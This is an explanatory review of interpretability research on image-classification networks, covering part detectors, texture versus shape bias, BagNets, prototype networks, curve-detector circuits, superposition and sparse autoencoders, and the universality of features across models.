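In their paper on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos praise *GAN Dissection* because it predicts that changing particular units will change a particular object in the picture. Finding only that some units' activity correlates with windows would have been a weaker result. They also ask researchers to state falsifiable hypotheses, to quantify their results instead of relying on a few examples, and to run experiments with people whenever a method is meant to inform people.

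The strong hypothesis about curve units and round objects has mixed support when applied to other units. In late layers, switching off units selective for a feature hurts the network's performance on images with that feature. For example, the network gets worse at bedrooms without a bed unit, and worse at ski resorts without snow and mountain units. But the correlation of 0.22 only weakly supports the prediction that the damage is proportional to selectivity, so a unit's selectivity alone doesn't show that the network needs it.

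The random directions that Zhou and colleagues used are too weak a test of the competing hypothesis, that directions spread over many units matter more. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating a single readable unit in a language model had a negligible effect, while removing the direction for the same feature did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction.

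Newer work on other networks also finds class-specific effects, but selectivity remains an unreliable guide to how a unit affects the output. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that switching off class-specific neurons in an audio model affected the classification of those classes more than switching off the same number of random neurons. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that activations in the late layers of a vision transformer reveal the class better than those in earlier layers, but that the most active features in these late layers tend to lower the score of the class they indicate.

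## Object parts inside the network

Knowing that a unit responds to airplanes does not explain how the network recognizes an airplane. The usual explanation is the hierarchy Zeiler and Fergus described in 2013, in which edges form parts, such as wheels and wings, and parts form objects. In a 2015 review, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton gave the same explanation, writing that later layers "detect objects as combinations of these parts".

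This explanation combines the weak claim that some units respond to object parts with the strong claim that the network also uses the arrangement of those parts. If the strong claim is true, the network would not recognize a dog whose eyes, snout and ears were in the wrong places.

Apart from pictures, Zeiler and Fergus's evidence about object parts came from one small experiment. They covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs and recorded how the activations changed. In the fifth layer, covering an eye or the nose changed the activations more consistently across dogs than covering random patches did. In the seventh layer, this difference had almost disappeared.

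### Turning units into part detectors

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used a count as evidence instead of pictures. They attribute the parts claim to Simonyan and colleagues as well, but that earlier work showed only class images and saliency maps and made no claim about individual layers.

The test used PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which people outlined the parts of objects. It covered 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, counting a cat's head and a cow's head separately. The network was an AlexNet trained first on ImageNet and then to detect objects. Each local peak in a unit's activation map counted as a detection, and the peak's receptive field served as a first guess at the part's location.

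These guesses were poor because a receptive field in the fifth layer covers most of the object. The researchers therefore made the task easier in several ways. For each pair of unit and part, they trained a regressor, a simple formula that moves and resizes the box to fit the part. They also searched for the best combination of units for each part with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the most successful candidates. They cropped the photographs to the object and tested the network on images from its own training set.

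A detection counted as correct if its box and the part's box had an intersection over union of at least 0.4. Each part was scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the detector finds most instances with few false alarms.

| Part | Layer 1, best unit | Layer 5, best unit | Layer 5, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| Cat's head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
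| Cow's head | 12.9 | 24.6 | 41.7 |
| Horse's ear | 0.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Person's foot | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Mean of all 105 parts | 9.0 | 19.0 | 24.2 |

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as emerged if the best combination of units in layer 5 scored above 30. By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts emerged. For 71 parts, a combination of units found more than half of the instances, but often with many false alarms. Without the regressor, the mean score for the best single units in layer 5 fell from 19.0 to 6.1.

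Even 34 may be too many, because one first-layer unit, which responds only to a tiny patch of edge or color, scored 48.7 as a detector of horses' torsos. The regressor receives the position of the activation, and in a photograph cropped to a horse the torso is nearly always in the same place. The regressor can therefore draw a good box around the torso whatever the unit responds to. Large parts benefit most from this, and scores did rise with part size (a correlation of 0.7). But bicycle wheels and people's heads scored well despite being fairly small, so size doesn't fully explain the scores.

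The mean score in the last convolutional layer also depended on training. It was 26.1 for a VGG-16 trained to detect objects, 23.2 for an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet's labels, and 18.1 for an AlexNet trained on scenes. Networks seem to learn parts to the extent that parts help with their task.

### Why parts looked so common

PASCAL-Part omits many parts, such as car door handles, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked two annotators what each of the 256 units in layer 5 responded to. For each kind of object, the annotators saw the ten images that activated the unit most and named a concept if at least seven of the images shared it. On average, 7% of the units matched a part of the object, 3% matched background such as grass, and 10% matched something else, often a color or a piece of a part. Most of the remaining units matched nothing the annotators could identify.

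The 7% figure applies to one kind of object at a time. A unit that matches no part of a car may match a part of a bird, so the share of units that match a part of *some* object must be at least as high. One unit responded to wheels, legs and paws in photographs of cars, cows and cats respectively, so any single name for it would be misleading.

The annotators' judgments also help explain the earlier impression. By their standard, 59 of the 105 parts emerged, compared with 34 when every image and false alarm counted. Zeiler and Fergus chose their units at random but showed only the nine strongest activations of each, which gave the same favorable picture that the annotators saw. For the same reason, individual units had looked like better object detectors than they were.

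Studying only the units that matter to the network's output is a second kind of selection that makes parts look common. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ablated each unit in turn and measured the drop in the class score. On average, only about nine of the 256 units clearly mattered for a given class, and 40% of those matched a part. Parts were nearly six times as common among the important units as among all units.

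This also supports the weak claim. Removing the nine or so important units together lowered the average class score of 69.2 by 48.6, while removing all the others lowered it by 28.8. Recognition therefore depends heavily on parts, even though they make up a small share of what the layer represents. Blacking out parts in the photographs gave similar results. Hiding a bicycle's wheels lowered its score a great deal, and the parts whose removal lowered scores the most also tended to have good detectors. Network Dissection, which matched units to labeled pixels, later found units for parts too, though at a very low threshold.

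### A cat with the skin of an elephant

None of this shows that a network puts the parts together. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether shape matters at all, using images in which shape and texture disagree. The images were made with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. One has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, and a standard ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant.

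The experiment used 1,280 such images from 16 categories. The researchers kept only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and defined shape bias as

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers}+\text{texture answers}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks' values were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

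Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the networks' design causes this reliance on texture by repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81%. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use shape, but ordinary ImageNet training does little to make them do so.

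### Classifying from small patches

How little reason became clear from a network that cannot use the arrangement of parts at all. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50 so that each unit in its last convolutional layer receives input from only a small square patch of the image. The resulting network, called BagNet, computes evidence for every class from each patch separately and averages it over the *N* patches:

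$$S_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}e_c(p)$$

The formula does not include the position of a patch. Five wheels scattered over an otherwise empty image would therefore give a BagNet stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

BagNet's top five answers included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs when it used patches 33 pixels wide, and for 80.5% when it used 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%. Because BagNet's evidence comes from separate patches, researchers could see what it had learned. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers are often photographed holding their catch.

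A 33-pixel patch can contain an eye, a beak or part of a wheel, and BagNets use such parts. Their success is compatible with the weak claim about parts, but it counts against the strong one because it shows that we can't infer from good ImageNet accuracy that a network assembles parts into objects.

The evidence that ordinary networks work like BagNets is convincing for VGG-16 and less so for its successors. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture program that destroys the overall shape but keeps the local patterns, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered separate patches of an image, first one at a time and then together. In VGG-16, the combined effect was close to the sum of the single effects when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, as it would be in a BagNet. Deeper networks such as ResNet-152 combined distant parts of the image more.

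### Was it texture?

By 2025, several groups had found problems with the images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. The textures also contain bits of shape, such as clock hands. The human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to answer by shape.

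Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time instead of making two kinds conflict. They cut the image into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt global or local shape. They suppressed texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping edges, and they removed color. The table gives the resulting accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

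| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias toward texture. The claim about texture agrees with the experiment on repainted photographs, which had already shown that the bias depends on training. The claim about shape is less secure because, by the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of an image's texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of its shape. The shuffle also creates dozens of artificial edges, as they acknowledge. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle than from the smoothing without relying more on shape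 than on texture.

Testing a network on images whose shape and texture conflict can give a different result from testing it on images with one of the two removed. A ResNet-50 may classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant and still recognize most cats whose fur has been smoothed.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the 2018 images are hard to recognize. When convolutional networks could choose among all of ImageNet's classes, their top answer matched the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Shape bias doesn't show how often a network recognizes either one, because it is a ratio. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. People agreed fairly well about the shapes but poorly about the textures, which may partly explain why they had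 answered with the shape so often.

The replacement test by Kim and colleagues shows shape and texture separately. It has ten categories that people recognize by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognize by texture, such as brain coral. Each image scores 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct class in the network's list of answers. On this test, ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old images. But Kim and colleagues chose the categories so that both kinds would be easy to recognize, which makes a balanced score more likely. The old images still favor texture by 21 to 4. "Biased toward texture" is still a fair description of how these networks resolve that particular conflict, but not of everything they use.

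### The same pieces in a different order

A third test comes closest to the strong claim. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces. Each set forms one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. A network gets credit only if it recognizes both. Since both images contain the same pieces, local patterns cannot distinguish them. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

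| Network | Both objects recognized |
|---|---|
| BagNets (three patch sizes) | 1.4–5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels (ViT-B/16) | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14), trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16), trained on images with text | 77.8% |

ResNet-50 scores well above chance, so it uses the arrangement to some extent. But in every one of its layers, two images made of the same pieces produced more similar activations than two images of the same kind of object. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, one of the best transformers, images of the same kind of object produced the more similar activations. When Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in the middle layers of DINOv2 to neighboring parts of the image, its score dropped sharply. This is direct evidence that DINOv2 combines distant parts.

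Training on repainted photographs had greatly raised shape bias, but it had little or no effect on this score. A network can apparently learn to rely on outlines instead of texture without becoming much better at recognizing how an object's parts fit together.

The strong claim therefore holds up poorly for the networks that inspired it and better for some newer ones. Even for those newer networks, the test shows only that the arrangement of the pieces matters. The pieces are arbitrary squares rather than object parts such as snouts and ears, and Doshi and colleagues say they did not directly test how a network builds objects from parts.

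### Networks built to reason from parts

If ordinary networks do not reliably reason from parts, engineers can try to build one that has to. The best-known attempt is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, applied to photographs of 200 bird species. An ordinary convolutional network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of activations at each position. ProtoPNet then compares these lists with prototypes, ten for each species, which are lists of the same length. For prototype $p_j$, the score is

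$$g_j=\max_{z}\,\log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

where *z* runs over the 49 positions and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The closer the best-matching position is to the prototype, the higher the score. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the one for a Brewer's sparrow's head 1.447. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The final layer computes a weighted sum of all the scores for each species.

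During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest list of activations from a training photograph of the same species, so each prototype corresponds to a real patch that a user can look at. To show where a prototype matched a new photograph, the program enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the photograph's size and marks the region with the highest similarity. It then shows the user the two patches side by side and presents them as looking alike.

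Chen and colleagues contrasted this with saliency maps, writing that the "explanations generated by our network are actually used during classification". This is true of the similarity scores but less clear for the patches shown on the screen. Each grid position is displayed as a 32-pixel square, but its activations depend on a much larger receptive field, so a high score for a marked head may partly depend on pixels well outside the mark.

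Two patches with similar activations may not look alike to a person either. Brendel and Bethge had raised this objection in a footnote, and Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested it in two experiments in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* In the first, they altered photographs of birds with noise too faint to see, chosen to make a head prototype match the bird's stomach. The prototype matched the stomach with very high similarity scores, and the network still named the right species. Deliberate noise can fool almost any network, so this experiment shows that such mismatches are possible, but not how often they happen.

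Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment is more worrying, because the failure doesn't require anyone to attack the network. They compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves traces that people hardly notice. For compressed test photographs of those species, the explanations looked sensible, with heads matched to heads, but the similarity scores dropped sharply for uncompressed versions of the same photographs. The network had learned to use the compression, which a user could not have known from seeing two matching heads. The evidence is mostly individual examples. Extra training made the matches more robust but the network somewhat less accurate.

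A pair of matching patches also doesn't show whether the network matched them by color, texture or shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a second explanation to each prototype to address this. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) tests whether positions in the grid correspond to positions in the photograph by modifying the image and measuring how much the similarity map changes. ProtoPNet did worse than TesNet, a related network, but its maps became more consistent when it was trained with an additional penalty and masked images. In the HIVE study, which included ProtoPNet, people found most explanations for wrong predictions convincing, so users are unlikely to notice such faults on their own.

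Prototypes do not remove the preference for texture. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026), a network with prototypes had a texture bias of 63% on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, and 73% when the shapes were unfamiliar. Adding a penalty for using texture reduced the bias to 30%, but the network still identified the shape in only 30% of the images. A network that compares parts, as ProtoPNet does, can still compare wings by their plumage rather than their shape.

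### Finding parts without labels

Other researchers train networks to divide objects into parts without part labels. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Dual Representation Alignment* (2024) traces this field to programs that mark single points, such as the tip of a beak. Current methods assign every pixel of the object to a part.

Part-discovery methods typically look for about eight parts, shared by all the classes in a dataset, and need assumptions about what a part is. Many earlier methods assume that each part is a compact blob that appears once per image, which suits a bird's head better than its legs. *PDiscoFormer* (2024), which uses a vision transformer, requires only that parts form connected regions.

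Most of the leading methods learn by reconstructing the photograph from descriptions of its parts. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025) reports that this often fails because the descriptions capture what a part is rather than how it looks, so the reconstruction is poor and the parts do not line up well with the object, especially in complex scenes. The paper still calls reliable discovery of meaningful parts "a significant challenge". So networks can learn a handful of consistent parts when designers fix the number of parts and constrain their form. A classifier trained only on labels has no such constraints, which fits the finding that AlexNet had usable detectors for about a third of the parts people had marked.

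## Curve detectors, circuits and neurons with several meanings

Experiments on object parts mostly compared images with activations, without examining the weights. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed examining them. If a network builds a car detector from wheel and window detectors, the weights between those units should show it.

The researchers worked mainly on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. It has around 10,000 units, few enough for a group of people to examine one by one, according to Distill, the online journal that published the work.

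### The three claims in detail

The first claim, that features are a network's basic units and correspond to directions, covers more than single neurons. A single neuron is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Olah and colleagues mostly studied single neurons, but the claim could still hold even if many of them turned out to have no clear meaning.

Many of the circuits they examined for the second claim, that people can read algorithms from the weights, had fewer than a dozen features.

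The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues wrote that circuits research could continue even if this were false. But researchers might then have to start over with every important network, instead of building a catalogue that applies to many.

### Ten curve detectors

Olah and colleagues' best-studied example is a family of ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each unit responds to curves in one orientation with a radius of roughly 60 pixels. Curves are a useful test case because they fall between edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect, and ears or faces, which many researchers doubt networks detect. The group offered seven kinds of evidence that the units detect curves.

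| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Synthesized images | Images optimized to activate the units show curves |
| Photographs | Strong activations come from curves in the expected orientation, moderate ones from imperfect curves |
| Drawn curves | Units respond to the expected orientation, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotated photographs | As one unit's activation falls, that of the unit for the next orientation rises |
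| Incoming weights | The weights describe a plausible way of detecting curves |
| Outgoing weights | Later units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors |
| Hand-written weights | Weights set by a person produce similar detectors |

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes the first four in detail. For unit 379, Cammarata labeled more than 800 images from across the unit's activation range without seeing the activations. He used the labels "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", and they matched the activations well. This is a much stricter test than examining only the top images, which is how object detectors had looked best.

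The unit is less reliable at low activations. It is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images that would count as curves seem to activate it weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues gave no precision or recall figures because labeling errors among the many weak activations would have dominated the recall. Instead, they measured how much each range of activations contributes to the unit's mean activation. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for 10% of image patches and 20 for 0.5% of them. Each group adds 0.1 to the mean, although the strong activations are twenty times rarer.

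By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's activation. The researchers attributed the rest to labeling errors and noisy images. To support this, they visualized which units in the layer below had activated the detector, and often saw faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But that layer consists partly of line detectors and smaller curve detectors, so the visualizations would probably contain pieces of curves whether or not the images did. The 55% may be an underestimate, but this check is not enough to show that.

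The drawn curves are more convincing than the photographs, because many of the photographs that most activate unit 379 show clocks, and only an artificial image can separate a clock from its round edge. Simple drawings of curves raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Color and brightness made little difference. The detectors were fragile, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

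### Reading a circuit from its weights

The layer below mixed3b contains simpler curve detectors. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each of the ten units. When the early detector and the later unit have the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve of that orientation. The later unit therefore adds up evidence for small pieces of curve at the places where they would form a longer one. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve that bends the opposite way lowers the sum.

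The pattern of weights rotates with the detector's orientation, so someone who understands one of the ten units largely understands the others. But this description is simplified. The 5 × 5 grid combines two successive sets of weights and ignores a ReLU between them, and the circuit has many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation by using it to write a curve detector. They set the weights of a small network by hand, without copying the trained ones. The artificial units' activations for drawn curves approximated those of the trained units across a range of radii and orientations, but the artificial units were less robust to changes in color and texture.

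This is good evidence that the explanation describes a method that works. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses exactly that method, because different weights can produce similar outputs. A match on drawn curves also doesn't show how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the artificial units in place.

Circuits in later layers have had less scrutiny. Olah and colleagues describe one for dog heads that spans four layers. One set of units responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, each set inhibits the other, and a final group responds to both. The weights of some units favor a head on the correct side of the neck. This supports the strong claim that networks use the arrangement of parts, but doesn't show how much a classification depends on it. Olah and colleagues planned an article to test their explanation by editing the weights, but Distill's list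 of articles in the series doesn't include one.

### What other people checked

The people who made these claims also did most of the testing. The closest outside check is Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which repeated the experiment with drawn curves and again found units tuned to different orientations. Before repeating the experiment, Gorton found that a copy of InceptionV1 in the software library Lucent behaved differently from the original, and corrected it.

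Others found similar structures in different networks. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) examined an AlexNet unit that responds to concentric circles, and removed the weights that the unit did not need for particular images. The unit's responses to arcs in different orientations depended on separate weights, while its responses to arcs of different sizes in the same orientation shared weights, as one would expect of a circle detector built from curve detectors. Kim and colleagues had people rate neurons and learned directions in vision transformers, and found curve detectors in the second layer of one transformer that together covered all angles. Neither study repeated the test with hand-written weights.

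### Three features in two units

Many units are harder to describe than the curve detectors. One in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. Polysemantic units make circuits hard to read because a connection between two units with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 connections between features.

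One circuit suggests how such units arise. A unit in layer mixed4c detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal goes to several units that mainly respond to dogs, and no unit is just for cars. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves units. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart because the two seldom appear in the same place.

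Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea in tiny networks. Such a network compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list of activations *h*, then tries to recover the features:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

Take three features and two activations. Give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=(-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad w_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

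To recover a feature, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds the products. With *b* = 0, this gives:

| Features present | Activations | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

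The model recovers a feature perfectly when it appears alone, because the ReLU removes its interference with the other two. When two features appear together, the model recovers each at half strength, and when all three appear, they cancel out. The first activation changes with all three features, so no single name for it would be correct.

Whether superposition reduces the error depends on how rare the features are. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, the average squared error is about 0.004, compared with about 0.05 for a network that stores two features separately and guesses a constant for the third. If each is present half of the time, the error is 0.56 with superposition and 0.25 without it.

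In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, a network with five features to store and two activations kept only the two most important features when all five were common. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. This shows that training can produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, where nobody has a list of the true features.

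### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer stores features in superposition, the task is to find their directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two steps. The encoder turns the layer's activations *x* at one position into a longer list of feature activations *f*:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x-b)+c\bigr)$$

The decoder then rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, which together form the dictionary:

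$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimize

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that favors using few directions at a time. Without the penalty, the dictionary could consist of the original units, which would rebuild *x* perfectly but explain nothing. The k-sparse, or TopK, autoencoder has no penalty and instead keeps only the *k* largest feature activations.

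A sparse description can differ from the features the network uses. In the example with three features, describing the activations (0.5, 0.87) as the sum of $w_1$ and $w_2$ incurs a penalty of 2λ. A fourth direction pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would reduce the penalty to λ. If the two features often appear together, the autoencoder may therefore learn a single direction for the pair.

### The missing curve detectors

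The ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave gaps between some orientations. Cammarata and colleagues had attributed these gaps partly to "double curve" detectors, units that each respond to two very different orientations. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, including one for mixed3b with eight times as many directions as units. Some of the learned directions closely matched known curve detectors. Others responded to curves in orientations that the ten detectors miss.

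The autoencoder also split one double curve unit into three features, two that each respond to one curve and a third that responds to both. Gorton suspected that the double feature was an autoencoder error, and trained two more autoencoders with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the two single ones grew stronger. This fits the suspicion, but it also shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

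Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey. Its first autoencoders for mixed3b also covered only one of the layer's parallel branches, the one with 5 × 5 filters. In an autoencoder later trained on the whole layer, no feature lay entirely in that branch. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weights there, so a dictionary for a single branch is incomplete.

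*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the search to the next five layers, using sparse autoencoders with *k* = 32 and 16 times as many directions as inputs. Animal features tended to be in the 5 × 5 branches, and in one layer color features were mostly in the 1 × 1 branch. The animal features were for poses and positions in mixed4b, and for particular species by mixed4d and mixed4e.

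The branches specialize only partially. In one example, an animal feature had about 40% of its weight in the 5 × 5 branch, which is more than the 25% that an even split across the layer's four branches would give, but still less than half. Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full classification, so they don't show how much of these layers is interpretable.

### From units to directions to curves

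Gorton's results fit the first claim as Olah and colleagues worded it, since directions other than single units turned out to be meaningful. But the results count against studying a network unit by unit, which had missed several orientations of curve detectors, the best-studied family.

Circuits also seem clearer when researchers build them from learned directions instead of neurons. In vision transformers, Kim and colleagues measured how much of a class score remained when only the circuit was active. For a transformer trained on labels, the average over circuits of different sizes was 94% with learned directions and 61% with neurons. Random circuits averaged 30% with learned directions and 25% with neurons, so an arbitrary set of learned directions would not give the same advantage.

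Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) doubt that directions are the right description either. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, they multiplied all the activations in a layer by the same number, which leaves their direction unchanged. A larger multiple changed the network's answer for a cougar to "cheetah", because scaling switches some later ReLUs on or off. The answer should not have changed if only the direction carried the meaning. They still regard the hand-written curve circuit as a success for directions, and suggest that a direction has a stable meaning only within a limited range of activations.

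The strongest challenge concerns the curve detectors themselves. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the units and Gorton's directions are both slices of a single continuous structure. A simple version is a circle. Suppose a layer stores a curve's orientation θ as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. A unit that gives these the weights cos φ and sin φ computes

$$\cos\varphi\,\cos\theta+\sin\varphi\,\sin\theta=\cos(\theta-\varphi)$$

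which is highest when the curve's orientation is φ. Ten such units would look like ten curve detectors, and thirty would look like thirty, though the layer stores only one circle. On this account the missing detectors were never separate features. A larger dictionary just cuts the circle into more slices.

To test this, Fel and colleagues trained an autoencoder whose dictionary consists of blocks of directions instead of single directions. One block in InceptionV1 was active for curves of every orientation, and its activations formed a shape more complicated than a circle. A pattern that repeats every 360 degrees accounted for 59% of the variation, one that repeats every 180 degrees for 18%, and one that repeats every 120 degrees for 12%. The 180-degree pattern may explain the older puzzle of why some curve detectors in earlier layers also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees.

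The method assumes that features come in blocks, so finding one block is not independent proof that they do. Enough repeating patterns can also describe almost anything, although Fel and colleagues report that the curve block was far from what random data would give. In their tests on artificial data with known structures, blocks recovered the structures much better than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did, which is reassuring. Cammarata is one of the paper's many authors, so the revision comes partly from the original team.

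This leaves the curve circuit mostly intact, since the next layer still receives its input through the ten units and their weights. But the list of features would have one entry for curve orientation instead of ten or thirty.

### Do the same features recur?

The evidence for universality is strongest in the earliest layers. Olah and colleagues considered it widely accepted that the first layer of a vision network learns edge filters, and many networks share color features too. They also found curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on scenes instead of objects. The same networks had high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other and may help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Researchers had expected curve detectors, which *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes were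 already known from animal brains. They had not expected high-low frequency detectors, so it is harder to explain the recurrence of these units as researchers finding what they were looking for.

Curve detectors in many networks also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and nobody has established why.

Matching whole layers is harder. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried three ways of aligning separately trained networks: pairing units one to one, predicting each unit from a few units in the other network, and matching groups with groups. Only some features recurred reliably. Groups of units often covered the same space of activations even when the individual units did not correspond. For example, two networks might represent the same circle of curve orientations but have detectors at different angles, so no unit in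 one would have an exact partner in the other.

Olah and colleagues thought such correlations were not enough, because detectors for fur texture and dogs' bodies would be active for many of the same photographs despite being different features. To establish that circuits recur, they wanted researchers to find matching features in several layers of several networks and then show that the weights connecting those features also match across networks. Cammarata and colleagues had planned a third article on curve detectors that would compare networks, but Distill's list includes only the first two.

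Later comparisons used activations rather than weights. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained a shared dictionary on several networks at once and found common features for curves and crosses. DINOv2 responded to larger curves and crosses than the other networks did. The paper acknowledges that the shared training favors features that all the networks have. The method can therefore find common features but can't measure how much of each network they make up.

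Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) address that question for late layers in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They recorded the activations in the second-to-last layer of 162 vision models for 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they computed how similar every pair of photographs was and summarized the similarities with 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a score. They then paired each model's dimensions with those of every other model and measured how well the scores agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

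The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, so even the most universal dimensions scored well below the 0.84 typical of two runs of the analysis on the same model. Untrained networks scored close to 0. When people looked at the top photographs for each dimension, they found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions but in only 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped objects by kind, such as animals or food. Architecture, training data and model size did not explain which dimensions were universal.

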